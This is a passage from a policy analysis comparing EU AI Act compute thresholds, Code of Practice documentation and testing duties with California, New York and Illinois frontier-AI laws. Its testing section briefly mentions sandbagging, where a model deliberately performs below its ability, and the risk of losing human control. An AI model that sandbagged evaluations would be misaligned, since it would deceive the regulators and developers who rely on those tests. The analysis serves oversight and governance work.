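The rule has some odd results. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, a modifier that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^25 without becoming a provider, which is twice the compute that creates a presumption of systemic risk in a new model. For a modifier that neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

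A model can also pass the threshold without either company having to notify the Commission. If the original took 9 × 10^24 operations and another firm adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. But the original developer stayed below 10^25, and the modifier added only 22 percent of the original compute, which is less than one third. If the Commission learned of the model, it could still treat the modifier as a provider, because it calls the one-third figure indicative and the ultimate test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly.

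California's SB 53 has no such fraction. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that a developer applies to an earlier model. It is unclear whether a firm that makes a small change to another company's 10^26 model becomes a frontier developer.

### Four developers under the same laws

The table shows where four invented companies would stand if each had trained one language model from scratch and offered it in the EU and all three states. The New York and Illinois entries apply from January 2027.

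| Law or code | A: 3 × 10^24 operations, 50 million dollars in revenue | B: 3 × 10^25 operations, 50 million dollars | C: 2 × 10^26 operations, 200 million dollars | D: 2 × 10^26 operations, 2 billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | General-purpose model | Presumed systemic risk; must notify | Presumed systemic risk; must notify | Presumed systemic risk; must notify |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Transparency and copyright chapters | Also the safety and security chapter | Also the safety and security chapter | Also the safety and security chapter |
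| SB 53, California | Not covered | Not covered | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| RAISE Act, New York | Not covered | Not covered | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| SB 315, Illinois | Not covered | Not covered | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |

Developer B has a fortieth of Developer D's revenue. Both are in the same EU tier, but no American law covers B. B's best option in the EU may be to rebut its classification, since D trained with almost seven times as much compute. If B's model is nevertheless as capable as D's, B should stay in the EU tier, and the American statutes would still not cover it.

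Developers C and D used the same amount of compute, and their models could be equally dangerous. Only D must publish a safety framework in California, because the law also applies a revenue test, which reflects a judgement about who can afford the work. If C's revenue passes 500 million dollars, C becomes a large frontier developer the following year, even if its model has not changed.

That judgement made more sense when only rich companies could train at this scale. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations could fall from about 155 million dollars in 2024 to 31 million by 2029. It also reports that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, with just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars.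 A start-up with willing investors could spend that before it had any customers.

### How well compute predicts danger

Compute thresholds are based on the observation that more training tends to make a model better at most things, including dangerous ones. This relation is fairly reliable when the design, training method and data stay the same. But developers change all three, usually for the better, so a given number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

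Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the size of this effect in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If that pace continued, the compute needed to match a model that first took 10^26 operations would fall as follows:

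| Time since the first model | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 6.8 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

On the central estimate, the compute needed to train an equally capable model would fall below the American threshold almost at once and below the EU's after about 27 months. The estimate is based on how well models predict text and uses data that end in 2023, so it is only a rough guide to models that get much of their ability from reinforcement learning.

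Newer models do not always use more compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could get more improvement from additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a larger initial training run. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again, so the case is better evidence that compute is an unreliable way to rank models than that it has stopped mattering.

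The experts who advised California used "frontier" differently from the later statute. Bommasani and colleagues named eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025. These included xAI's Grok 3, which Maldonado identifies as the first model above 10^26 operations, and Claude 3.7, which is just below that threshold. They also included Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. If Alibaba had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the largest amount in the Commission's examples, the formula would give 6.9 × 10^24 operations. Later training would have had to raise that total more than fourteenfold for QwQ-32B to count as a frontier model in California.

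Distillation is probably the most serious problem for compute thresholds. A company can use the answers of a very capable model to train a much smaller one that inherits much of its behaviour. The EU count leaves out the larger model's training, so a distilled model may fall well below 10^25. The guidelines reduce the problem for companies that distil their own models, because the Commission interprets "model" broadly and treats a provider's later development work as part of the same model's life. They don't help when one company distils another's model. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but amendments removed the provision.

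Maldonado adds that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, use much of their compute when they answer questions. Training thresholds don't count that compute, so two models with the same training compute can perform very differently.

The purpose of a threshold determines whether it should rise or fall over time. If the concern is a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, because models trained with less and less compute will have that ability. If the concern is the unknown risks of the newest models, the threshold should rise with the leading developers' budgets. The EU definition, which refers to the most advanced models, points towards raising it. Raising it would release last year's leading models from the extra duties, even though they would be no less dangerous than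 before. But regulators would know more about them, which might justify lighter duties.

### How many models are above each line

Counts of covered models are rough because developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations, and 126 more that might be above it, when the Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025. Not all of these are general-purpose models on the EU market.

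Published counts of models above the 10^25 threshold conflict. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* reported twelve "notable" models, based on Epoch data from April 2026. A month later, Tech Jack Solutions' *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026) reported more than 30, also citing Epoch. The number is unlikely to have more than doubled in a month, and Epoch had already published a count of over 30 in June 2025, so the figure of twelve presumably reflects a narrower selection.

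Maldonado cites Epoch's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations of training compute by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. If that is right, a definition that covered no models when Biden adopted it will cover more than 200 within seven years. Most of them would be some way behind the leading models by then.

### The objections and the replies

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than 100 million dollars to train, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its critics predicted that this fixed threshold would come to cover routine development while missing small models that reached worrying abilities through efficient training. Newsom similarly argued in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more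 so, and that regulating only the largest and most expensive could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as SB 1047. The main difference is what happens when a developer crosses it. The later state bills dropped SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers, and concentrated on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This addresses the worry about routine development well, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some paperwork. It does not address Newsom's own point about small models, which SB 53 leaves out, as SB 1047 did.

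Google had made a broader case against thresholds in October 2023, while EU lawmakers were negotiating the final Act. *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* opposed a plan for overlapping tiers, including one for widely used general-purpose systems. Google argued that compute, user numbers and the quantity of training data don't measure risk. A system with few users could be dangerous if those users run critical infrastructure, while a system with millions of users may be used for trivial tasks. Google proposed to define any extra tier by performance in tests, and compared this to crash-testing a car instead of inspecting how the factory built it. The final Act has no separate tier for popular models, although the number of users is still a criterion for designation.

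The paper's main example describes two models trained with the same compute. One developer selects its data carefully and tests continuously, while the other does neither, so the models' risks differ. This shows that compute cannot measure the risk that remains after safeguards, but the threshold determines which developers must test and take precautions in the first place. If a law exempted careful developers, regulators would have to identify them before the law had required any evidence from them.

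The crash-test comparison also has a practical weakness. A manufacturer can test a car before selling it, but under a test-based tier, an AI developer would learn only after training whether it had been subject to duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Google also conceded that benchmarks were "still very nascent" and wanted voluntary codes to define them, which would have given the industry a large part in deciding whom the law covered.

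The best argument for using compute is that it can be a first filter. A developer knows its approximate compute before it spends the money, and a regulator can check the figure against chip purchases or cloud bills. Bommasani and colleagues took roughly this view when they called thresholds imperfect but necessary. On this reasoning, it is acceptable for a threshold to misclassify many models if the law has some way to correct the errors afterwards.

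The EU has more ways than the states to correct a compute threshold that misclassifies a model. A provider whose model exceeds the EU threshold can rebut the presumption that it poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The states have no procedure for exempting a harmless model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and no state authority can add a dangerous model below that line. The states' revenue test makes them more likely to miss dangerous models, because a company must meet both the compute and revenue conditions to owe the heavier duties, whereas a model can enter the EU tier through either compute or designation.

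### Moving the line, or regulating the company

The Act requires the Commission to amend the EU thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, and he expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. The threshold was still 10^25 in the Commission's online edition of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026.

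The delay has some justification, because companies plan training runs months ahead and a provider that has built a compliance programme around one threshold will not want it changed. But the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, so its slow progress suggests that the power to revise a threshold is a weaker safeguard than it appears. California's threshold is harder to update, because SB 53 provides only for an annual review, after which the legislature would have to pass an amendment.

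In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that, instead of classifying models, the law should apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development. They argue that much of the danger comes from what a company does as a whole, such as using unreleased models in its own research or failing to protect its technical secrets. A spending test would also avoid a dispute over each new model, and a big developer would still be covered if it distilled a large model into a small one.

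The $500 million revenue threshold is a step in this direction, but spending would be a better measure because it would cover laboratories with rich investors and few sales. Neither measure would cover a small firm that distilled a dangerous model from someone else's. To reach such a firm, a regulator needs the power to designate particular models and enough information to know that they exist.

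## What must be documented at each tier, and who may read it

A model's tier determines which documents its developer must write. In the EU, most of this material goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model. California and New York require much less documentation, but developers must publish most of it.

The AI Act sets out the EU duties, and the Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, fills in the detail. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign has the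 same duties under the Act, but it must show compliance in some other way and report its measures to the AI Office, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

### Every general-purpose model in the EU

Besides the technical documentation, copyright policy and training summary, Article 53 of the Act requires each provider to give information to companies that build on its model.

The Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines the technical documentation and the information for other companies in one form. Crosses beside each item mark which readers may have it, and some items become less precise for readers other than the AI Office:

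| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | The same range |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Number of days | A range, such as one to three months | Nothing |
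| How the provider obtained and selected its data | Description | Description | Nothing |
| How the provider filtered and processed its data | Description | Description | Description |
| Hardware needed to run the model | Nothing | Nothing | Description |

The authorities see none of this unless the AI Office asks for it. Its request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and may cover only the items that are strictly necessary at the time. Companies that build on the model receive the items meant for them without asking, and signatories must answer their further questions within 14 days except in unusual circumstances. Signatories keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

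Suppose the vendor of the CV ranking software in the earlier example built it on another firm's model. The vendor must consider whether its software scores women lower. The form has a field for how the model's provider looked for biases in the training data, but only the authorities may receive that information as a matter of course. The vendor would have to request it and argue that it needs the information to comply with the Act. A national authority investigating the vendor could obtain it through the AI Office.

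The Transparency chapter requires very little disclosure to the general public. Signatories must publish contact details so that the AI Office and other companies can request the documentation, and the chapter encourages them to consider publishing the rest. The main public document is the summary of training content. The Commission's template sorts the data by origin, such as web crawling, private collections from third parties and user data, and includes a list of the web domains the provider scraped most, which can be shorter for smaller firms. A newspaper may find its website on that list, but a novelist usually can't tell from the summary whether a company trained on her book.

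The copyright policy explains, among other things, how the provider respects publishers' opt-outs from data mining. The provider can keep the policy private, although the Copyright chapter encourages signatories to publish a summary.

### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts some open-source providers from having to produce technical documentation and information for other companies. To qualify, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use or excludes companies with many users does not qualify, and a provider that charges for the model loses the exemption.

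Two limits on the exemption matter more than the wording of licences. The provider must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary, and the exemption ends when the model carries systemic risk. A company therefore cannot avoid the heavier tier by giving its model away.

The exemption makes sense for information that a competent engineer can get from the published files, such as the model's size and hardware requirements. It makes less sense for information about training, because the parameters reveal little about where the data came from or how the provider screened it for illegal material, and the public summary covers only part of this. A hospital supplier that builds on an open model may therefore know less about how the model was trained than a supplier that pays for a closed one.

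### The safety framework and the Model Report

A provider whose model carries systemic risk must produce two larger documents. The safety framework describes the company's general method, and the Model Report applies it to a particular model. The Safety and Security chapter of the same *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the contents of both.

In the framework, the company defines measurable levels of danger for each main systemic risk, based on what a model can do, and explains which safeguards each level requires. It estimates when it will have a model above the highest level its models have reached, and names the people responsible for assessing risk. It also has to explain whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on its decisions to go ahead with a model.

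The Model Report is much more specific. Its main contents are:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how people use it, along with its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything)
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
- the results of all model evaluations that help explain the systemic risks, how the company ran and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
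- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators
- an outline of how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months.

An official who reads the sample outputs can tell whether a model scored zero on a hacking task because it refused to attempt it or because it tried and failed. The AI Office may ask for more samples.

| Document | Deadline |
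|---|---|
| Framework | Company approval within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release; copy to the AI Office within five business days of approval |
| Review of the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it |
| Model Report | By the day of release |
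| Update after a deliberate change to the model | Before the changed version goes on the market |
| Routine update for a company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |

A company may deliver its Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must supply an interim version that gives its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the wider risk landscape. People could therefore use a new model for three weeks before any official sees the test results.

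Each new version of either document must have a changelog, a dated note of what the company changed and why. This matters most for the framework. If a company raises a danger threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed it, the changelog should make the change easy to spot and require the company to explain it.

The AI Office receives both documents unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. Companies must also keep more detailed records of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years and hand them over on request. EU law requires the officials who receive this material to protect trade secrets.

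The public gets a summary at most. Signatories publish shortened versions of their reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information. The company is the first to judge what is necessary. The independent guide *Overview of the Code of Practice* paraphrases the condition as publishing when needed to reduce risks, leaving out "assess". The omission could be important because outside researchers help to assess risks, so under the Code's own wording it is hard to see when a summary of a leading model's report would be unnecessary.

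### What the American states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the model's languages, its types of output (such as text or images), its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns danger, but a large frontier developer must also include its summaries of catastrophic risk, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and what else it did to follow its framework.

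The large developer's published framework covers ten subjects, including the use of national and international standards, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters), and incident handling. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The EU changelog is similar, but not everyone can read it.

SB 53's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but does not risk a fine under the penalty section. A separate California law covering generative AI systems more broadly requires developers to post documentation about their training data.

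Under SB 53, a frontier developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 has no specific procedure for officials to request that text, though the Attorney General could presumably demand it in an investigation. The New York State Senate's 2025 version of the RAISE Act was stronger because it let the Attorney General see the unredacted safety protocol on request. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the amended act mentions only the duty to keep the unredacted text for five years.

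The most secret document that American law requires of AI developers is the summary of catastrophic risk from internal use. Large developers in California send it to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict it to staff who need to know its contents. It is exempt from the state's public records law because the Legislature found that publication could threaten public safety. SB 53 expressly allows the Office to pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, and requires yearly anonymised reports on both. It has no similar provision for the internal-use summaries, so the Office would have no set way to tell lawmakers if the summaries showed risks rising across the industry.

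New York's amended act is similar, with differences that give the state more control:

- In New York the Department of Financial Services has to agree to any departure from the three-monthly schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas a Californian developer can make that choice alone. Davis Wright Tremaine advises large developers to consider whether to negotiate a schedule with fewer summaries.
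- Large developers in New York must file a disclosure statement identifying certain owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. The department will publish a list of the companies that have filed.
- The department can write rules to implement the act, so it could later specify what a summary must contain. California gave the Office of Emergency Services no such general power.

Illinois will also require a disclosure statement and, a year later, a safety framework.

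### How the level of detail scales

The Safety and Security chapter opens with recitals, which are statements of purpose that guide interpretation of the commitments. Under recital (c), the scrutiny a company applies, including the level of detail in its documentation and reporting, should be proportionate to the systemic risk. Under recital (h), smaller companies should have simplified ways to comply and may be exempt from some reporting commitments. Smaller companies here include small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps, so a company with several hundred employees can qualify. Recitals do not themselves release anyone from a commitment, so their effect depends on the measures that follow.

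Recital (c) applies most clearly to the rules on "similarly safe or safer" models. Suppose that a company has assessed one model in full, found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office the report. It then builds a cheaper version. The company may treat the new model as similarly safe if it foresees no materially different way the model could cause harm, the model scores no higher than the old one on suitable benchmarks (small differences aside), and nothing else suggests a material increase in risk. It must still write a Model Report explaining why the comparison is valid, but it doesn't have to publish a summary of the report, update it every six months or get an independent evaluation.

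This relief is sensible, but it is easier for established companies to use. The older model must be the company's own or one for which it has all the information a full assessment needs. A new firm has no earlier models, and it can't see inside its competitors' closed ones. An open model may help if its developer also shares enough documentation. Any model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve as the comparison, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The standard for "safe" may therefore be a model that never went through the Code's assessment.

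Apart from this, few measures on documents apply recital (c). Companies may choose an appropriate number of risk scenarios and an appropriate level of detail for them, and a minor incident needs a less detailed report than a serious one. They needn't repeat assessments that are still valid. But the Code doesn't expressly let a large company write a shorter Model Report for a model it considers less dangerous. The company would have to argue from the recital, and the Code's glossary would limit that argument. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or reducing systemic risk, so saving effort isn't a sufficient reason.

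Recital (h) has more direct effects, most importantly in the Model Report, where smaller companies "may reduce the level of detail" as far as their size and capacity make it necessary. They may also make one board member responsible for overseeing risk instead of a committee, and have the board, rather than an internal auditor, review risk management. They may ask the AI Office for help with some matters, such as finding outside evaluators. No measure in the chapter exempts them from a reporting commitment, although the recital gives such an exemption as its example.

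The two recitals can conflict. If a small company builds a model as dangerous as any on the market, recital (c) favours a detailed report, while the concession in the Model Report rules allows a shorter one. The Code does not list the parts that must stay complete. The words "to the extent necessary" help limit the concession, because a firm that could afford a team to train the model will struggle to claim it cannot afford to describe its tests. But the company first decides what to leave out, and the AI Office may not know what is missing.

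### The same model from two developers

Suppose two companies train identical language models with 2 × 10^26 operations each and release them in 2027 in the EU, California and New York. The small company has 60 employees and 20 million euros in yearly revenue, and publishes its model's parameters under an open licence. The large company has 5 billion dollars in yearly revenue and sells access to its model, which stays on its own servers. Both have signed the Code.

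| Document | Small open-source firm | Large frontier developer | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Complete form, since the exemption excludes models with systemic risk | Complete form | AI Office and national authorities on request; some items for companies building on the model |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Company; public summary encouraged |
| Training summary | Yes, with a shorter list of domains | Yes | Public |
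| EU safety framework | Yes | Yes | AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| EU Model Report | Yes, with less detail if necessary | Yes, in full | AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| State transparency report | Seven basic items | Seven items plus summaries of risk assessments | Public |
| State safety framework | None | Yes | Public, with redactions |
| Internal-use summaries | None | Every three months, or on another schedule | State agency |
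| New York disclosure statement | None | Every two years | State agency; names published |

In the EU, the small firm must produce almost as many documents as the large one, but one of its reports can be shorter. On cyber tests, the large firm's report might describe each task, the tools the model had and how its scores compare with those of human experts. The small firm might give only a table of scores and a page of explanation. That could be enough for an official to see that the model is dangerous, but probably not to judge whether the tests were too easy.

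The American difference is much larger, and in one respect the lighter duty falls on the riskier model. Anyone can download the small firm's model and strip out its safeguards, and the firm cannot recall the copies. Yet the firm's transparency report need not mention catastrophic risk. Outsiders can partly make up for this by testing the open model as thoroughly as they like, whereas with the large firm's model they depend on the access the company allows.

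If both companies had used only 6 × 10^24 operations, neither would owe any of the state documents in the table, and normally neither would need an EU safety framework or Model Report. The small firm would owe only the copyright policy and the training summary. The large firm would also owe the documentation form because of its licence, but it could drop the form if it released its model on the small firm's terms.

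### Paperwork without benefit

One complaint is that companies spend time on documents that make nobody safer. The companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed about high-risk systems worried about the amount of paperwork. For general-purpose models, the basic tier looks like a modest burden. The suggested lengths in the EU form add up to about 3,000 words, and a provider that understands its own model should already have most of the facts. The Model Report takes far more work, but only a few companies have to write one.

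SB 53 also adds less work than its critics might expect. The Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and a developer can put the transparency report inside a system card, the document that companies commonly publish with a new model. Companies covered by both the Code and the state laws still have some duplicate work, but METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests that they can limit it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote this sample framework for an imaginary developer, basing it mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53.

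The complaint that proportionality weakens these duties is most convincing for the shortest document, California's basic transparency report. The report costs a company very little to produce, but most of its seven items would appear on any product page, and it doesn't help a reader judge whether the model is dangerous. Lawmakers reduced the burden on smaller frontier developers by removing the safety information that would have made the report useful.

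### Too little for the public

The opposite complaint is that outsiders cannot check what companies claim. California's Legislature partly agreed in SB 53, finding that some developers' voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. But the statute requires only summaries of risk assessments, and nobody can repeat a test from a summary. The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the amended act includes no such duty. The EU does require that kind of detail, but in documentation for the AI Office.

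There are good reasons to keep some details confidential. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would help someone who wanted to do the same. Published test questions also end up in the training data of later models, which makes the tests less informative. And a company may describe a weakness more frankly to a regulator than to its competitors and to lawyers looking for evidence. These reasons justify redacting particular passages, but they are weaker grounds for withholding a whole document, such as the list of tests a company ran.

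Models that companies use only internally remain the hardest case. The EU safety chapter, drafted by groups whose chairs came from outside the companies and included Yoshua Bengio, shows what one group of researchers thinks developers should disclose about them. A company must tell the AI Office whether it uses the model to develop, supervise or evaluate other models, and how it plans to use AI to improve the model over the following six months. It must also report changes that make risks harder to control, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

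The framework must take account of models the company uses as well as those it sells, but the Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. If a company uses a new model in its own research for nine months before release, the AI Office may not get a report on it during that time. California's quarterly summaries should arrive sooner, but they cover only the assessments the developer carried out, usually under a framework it wrote itself.

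The public gets neither of these documents in full. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to a third party, and giving the model to an outside evaluator doesn't count. A published framework describes how a company intends to manage a powerful model that it keeps to itself, but readers cannot learn from these documents whether such a model exists yet or what the company uses it for.

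## How much testing is required, and who decides that it is enough

Most of the evidence in a Model Report comes from tests, so a developer that tests little has little evidence to report. For models with systemic risk, the Code of Practice requires light evaluations throughout a model's life and a much more demanding assessment before release. The American state laws leave the amount of testing to the developer. Under both, the developer is the first to judge whether it has tested enough.

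### Lighter-touch evaluations and the full assessment

Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's Code, a company runs "lighter-touch" model evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses. These may depend on the time since the last test, the training compute used so far, the stage of development, or who can use the model and with what tools. The company must describe and justify the trigger points in its safety framework. For instance, it might run a set of automatically marked hacking exercises each time the training compute doubles, and again before it lets the model browse the web.

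In the full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

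| | Lighter-touch evaluation | Full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | At trigger points the company chooses | Before release, and again in certain circumstances |
| Quality of the tests | Need not meet Appendix 3 of the safety chapter | Must meet Appendix 3 |
| Independent outside evaluators | Not required | Required, with two exemptions |
| Consequence | May lead to broader tests or a full assessment | Determines whether the company may go ahead |

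A company must always complete a full assessment before releasing a model. After release, it must repeat the assessment if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for the model no longer holds, for example because a serious incident has occurred, the model has gained access to new tools, or advances in evaluation methods cast doubt on the earlier results. It must also do a full assessment for each six-monthly update to the Model Report.

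Results from lighter-touch tests can also lead to a full assessment, as can information from users or incidents. In these cases the Code leaves the decision to the company and sets no score that would require a full assessment. This matters most for a model used only by the company's own staff, because it may get only lighter-touch tests for months.

### What Appendix 3 demands

Appendix 3 requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself, which a company can support by running enough samples and keeping the test questions out of the training data. External validity means the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A test is reproducible if other researchers can repeat it and get consistent results.

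The most demanding rule concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. A model that scores zero on a hacking test because it refuses the task may still be able to do it. Testers may need better prompts, more computing time, additional tools, or a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse. The company must elicit the model's abilities at least as skillfully as the people who might misuse it would, and with tools at least as good as those customers are likely to connect to it. It must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

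The people who run the tests need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. They also need enough computing power and engineering help, partly because a software bug can make a model look less capable than it is. The Code describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods. Besides set tasks, the company must carry out open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, and test its safeguards against attempts to get round them.

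### Who judges the result

The company sets its own standard for acceptable risk through the danger levels in its framework. It may go ahead with a model only if the assessed risks, plus a safety margin, meet that standard. The margin must allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability and for safeguards that people might defeat. The Code lets the company express its risk estimate as a rating, such as "moderate", instead of a number.

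CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, welcomed the requirement to set these levels beforehand because it stops a company from adjusting its tolerance when it wants to release a model. This slightly overstates the protection, since a company can revise its framework if it records and explains the change. CSET also pointed out that people outside the company may tolerate less risk than the company does. The AI Office can challenge the company's decision, but nobody outside the company has to approve it before release.

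### Description without a standard in the American states

California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers describe their testing, but it sets no minimum testing period, elicitation standard or qualifications for testers. A developer that describes weak tests and then runs them has probably met this part of the law. The New York and Illinois laws are much the same on this point.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), researchers at the company Lexsi Labs, write that the vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring a third party's determination on safety. They argue that SB 53 kept the concern with catastrophic risk but removed the means of checking claims about it. They list civil penalties among the losses, which is misleading because SB 53 still allows fines for large developers. They are right about testing,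 though. The California attorney general can punish a developer that doesn't follow its framework, but will find it hard to punish one for poor tests that the framework accurately describes.

### Proportionality applied to a test

The AI Office held workshops on how much testing it can lawfully demand. Mougan and colleagues published the resulting ideas in *Science*, applying the three parts of the EU's proportionality test to model evaluations.

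An evaluation is suitable if it provides a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria for judging this:

- *Realistic.* The test reflects real conditions. A hacking test should include incomplete information and varied system configurations.
- *Sensitive.* The test detects meaningful differences in performance. A test that every model passes, or every model fails, does not.
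- *Specific.* The test measures something that matters for the particular risk, such as a step in a cyberattack.
- *Rigorous.* The test follows sound measurement practice, so that its results are valid and reliable.

A test can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the paper sets no pass mark.

To decide whether an evaluation is necessary, the regulator compares it with other tests. If another test is at least as informative and less burdensome, the regulator should use that one. Burden includes the cost of developing and running the test and how intrusive it is, such as whether it requires access to sensitive parts of the model.

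In this invented example, a regulator has scored four tests on how much information each provides and how much burden each imposes. Any test that scores at least 2 for information is suitable.

| Test | Information | Burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | Necessary if 3 points of information are enough |
| B | 6 | 4 | Necessary if the regulator needs more than A provides |
| C | 9 | 10 | Necessary if the regulator needs more than B provides |
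| D | 5 | 6 | Never necessary |

Test D can be ruled out because B provides more information for less burden. The other three remain because none of them is both less informative and more burdensome than another. Engineers call such a set a Pareto frontier.

The regulator then has to balance information against burden. Moving from A to B adds three points of information and three of burden, while moving from B to C adds three of information and six of burden. The second step may be excessive for a model that seems harmless but well worth it for one that might help someone make a pathogen. Mougan and colleagues would consider the latest estimate of the model's risk, the evaluators' confidence in it, and the provider's capacity.

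They recommend testing in stages, starting with tests that take little effort, such as multiple-choice questions. A model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to manage the real one, so evaluators may be able to stop there. If the model does well or the result is unclear, they move to harder and more realistic tests until they have enough confidence in the risk estimate.

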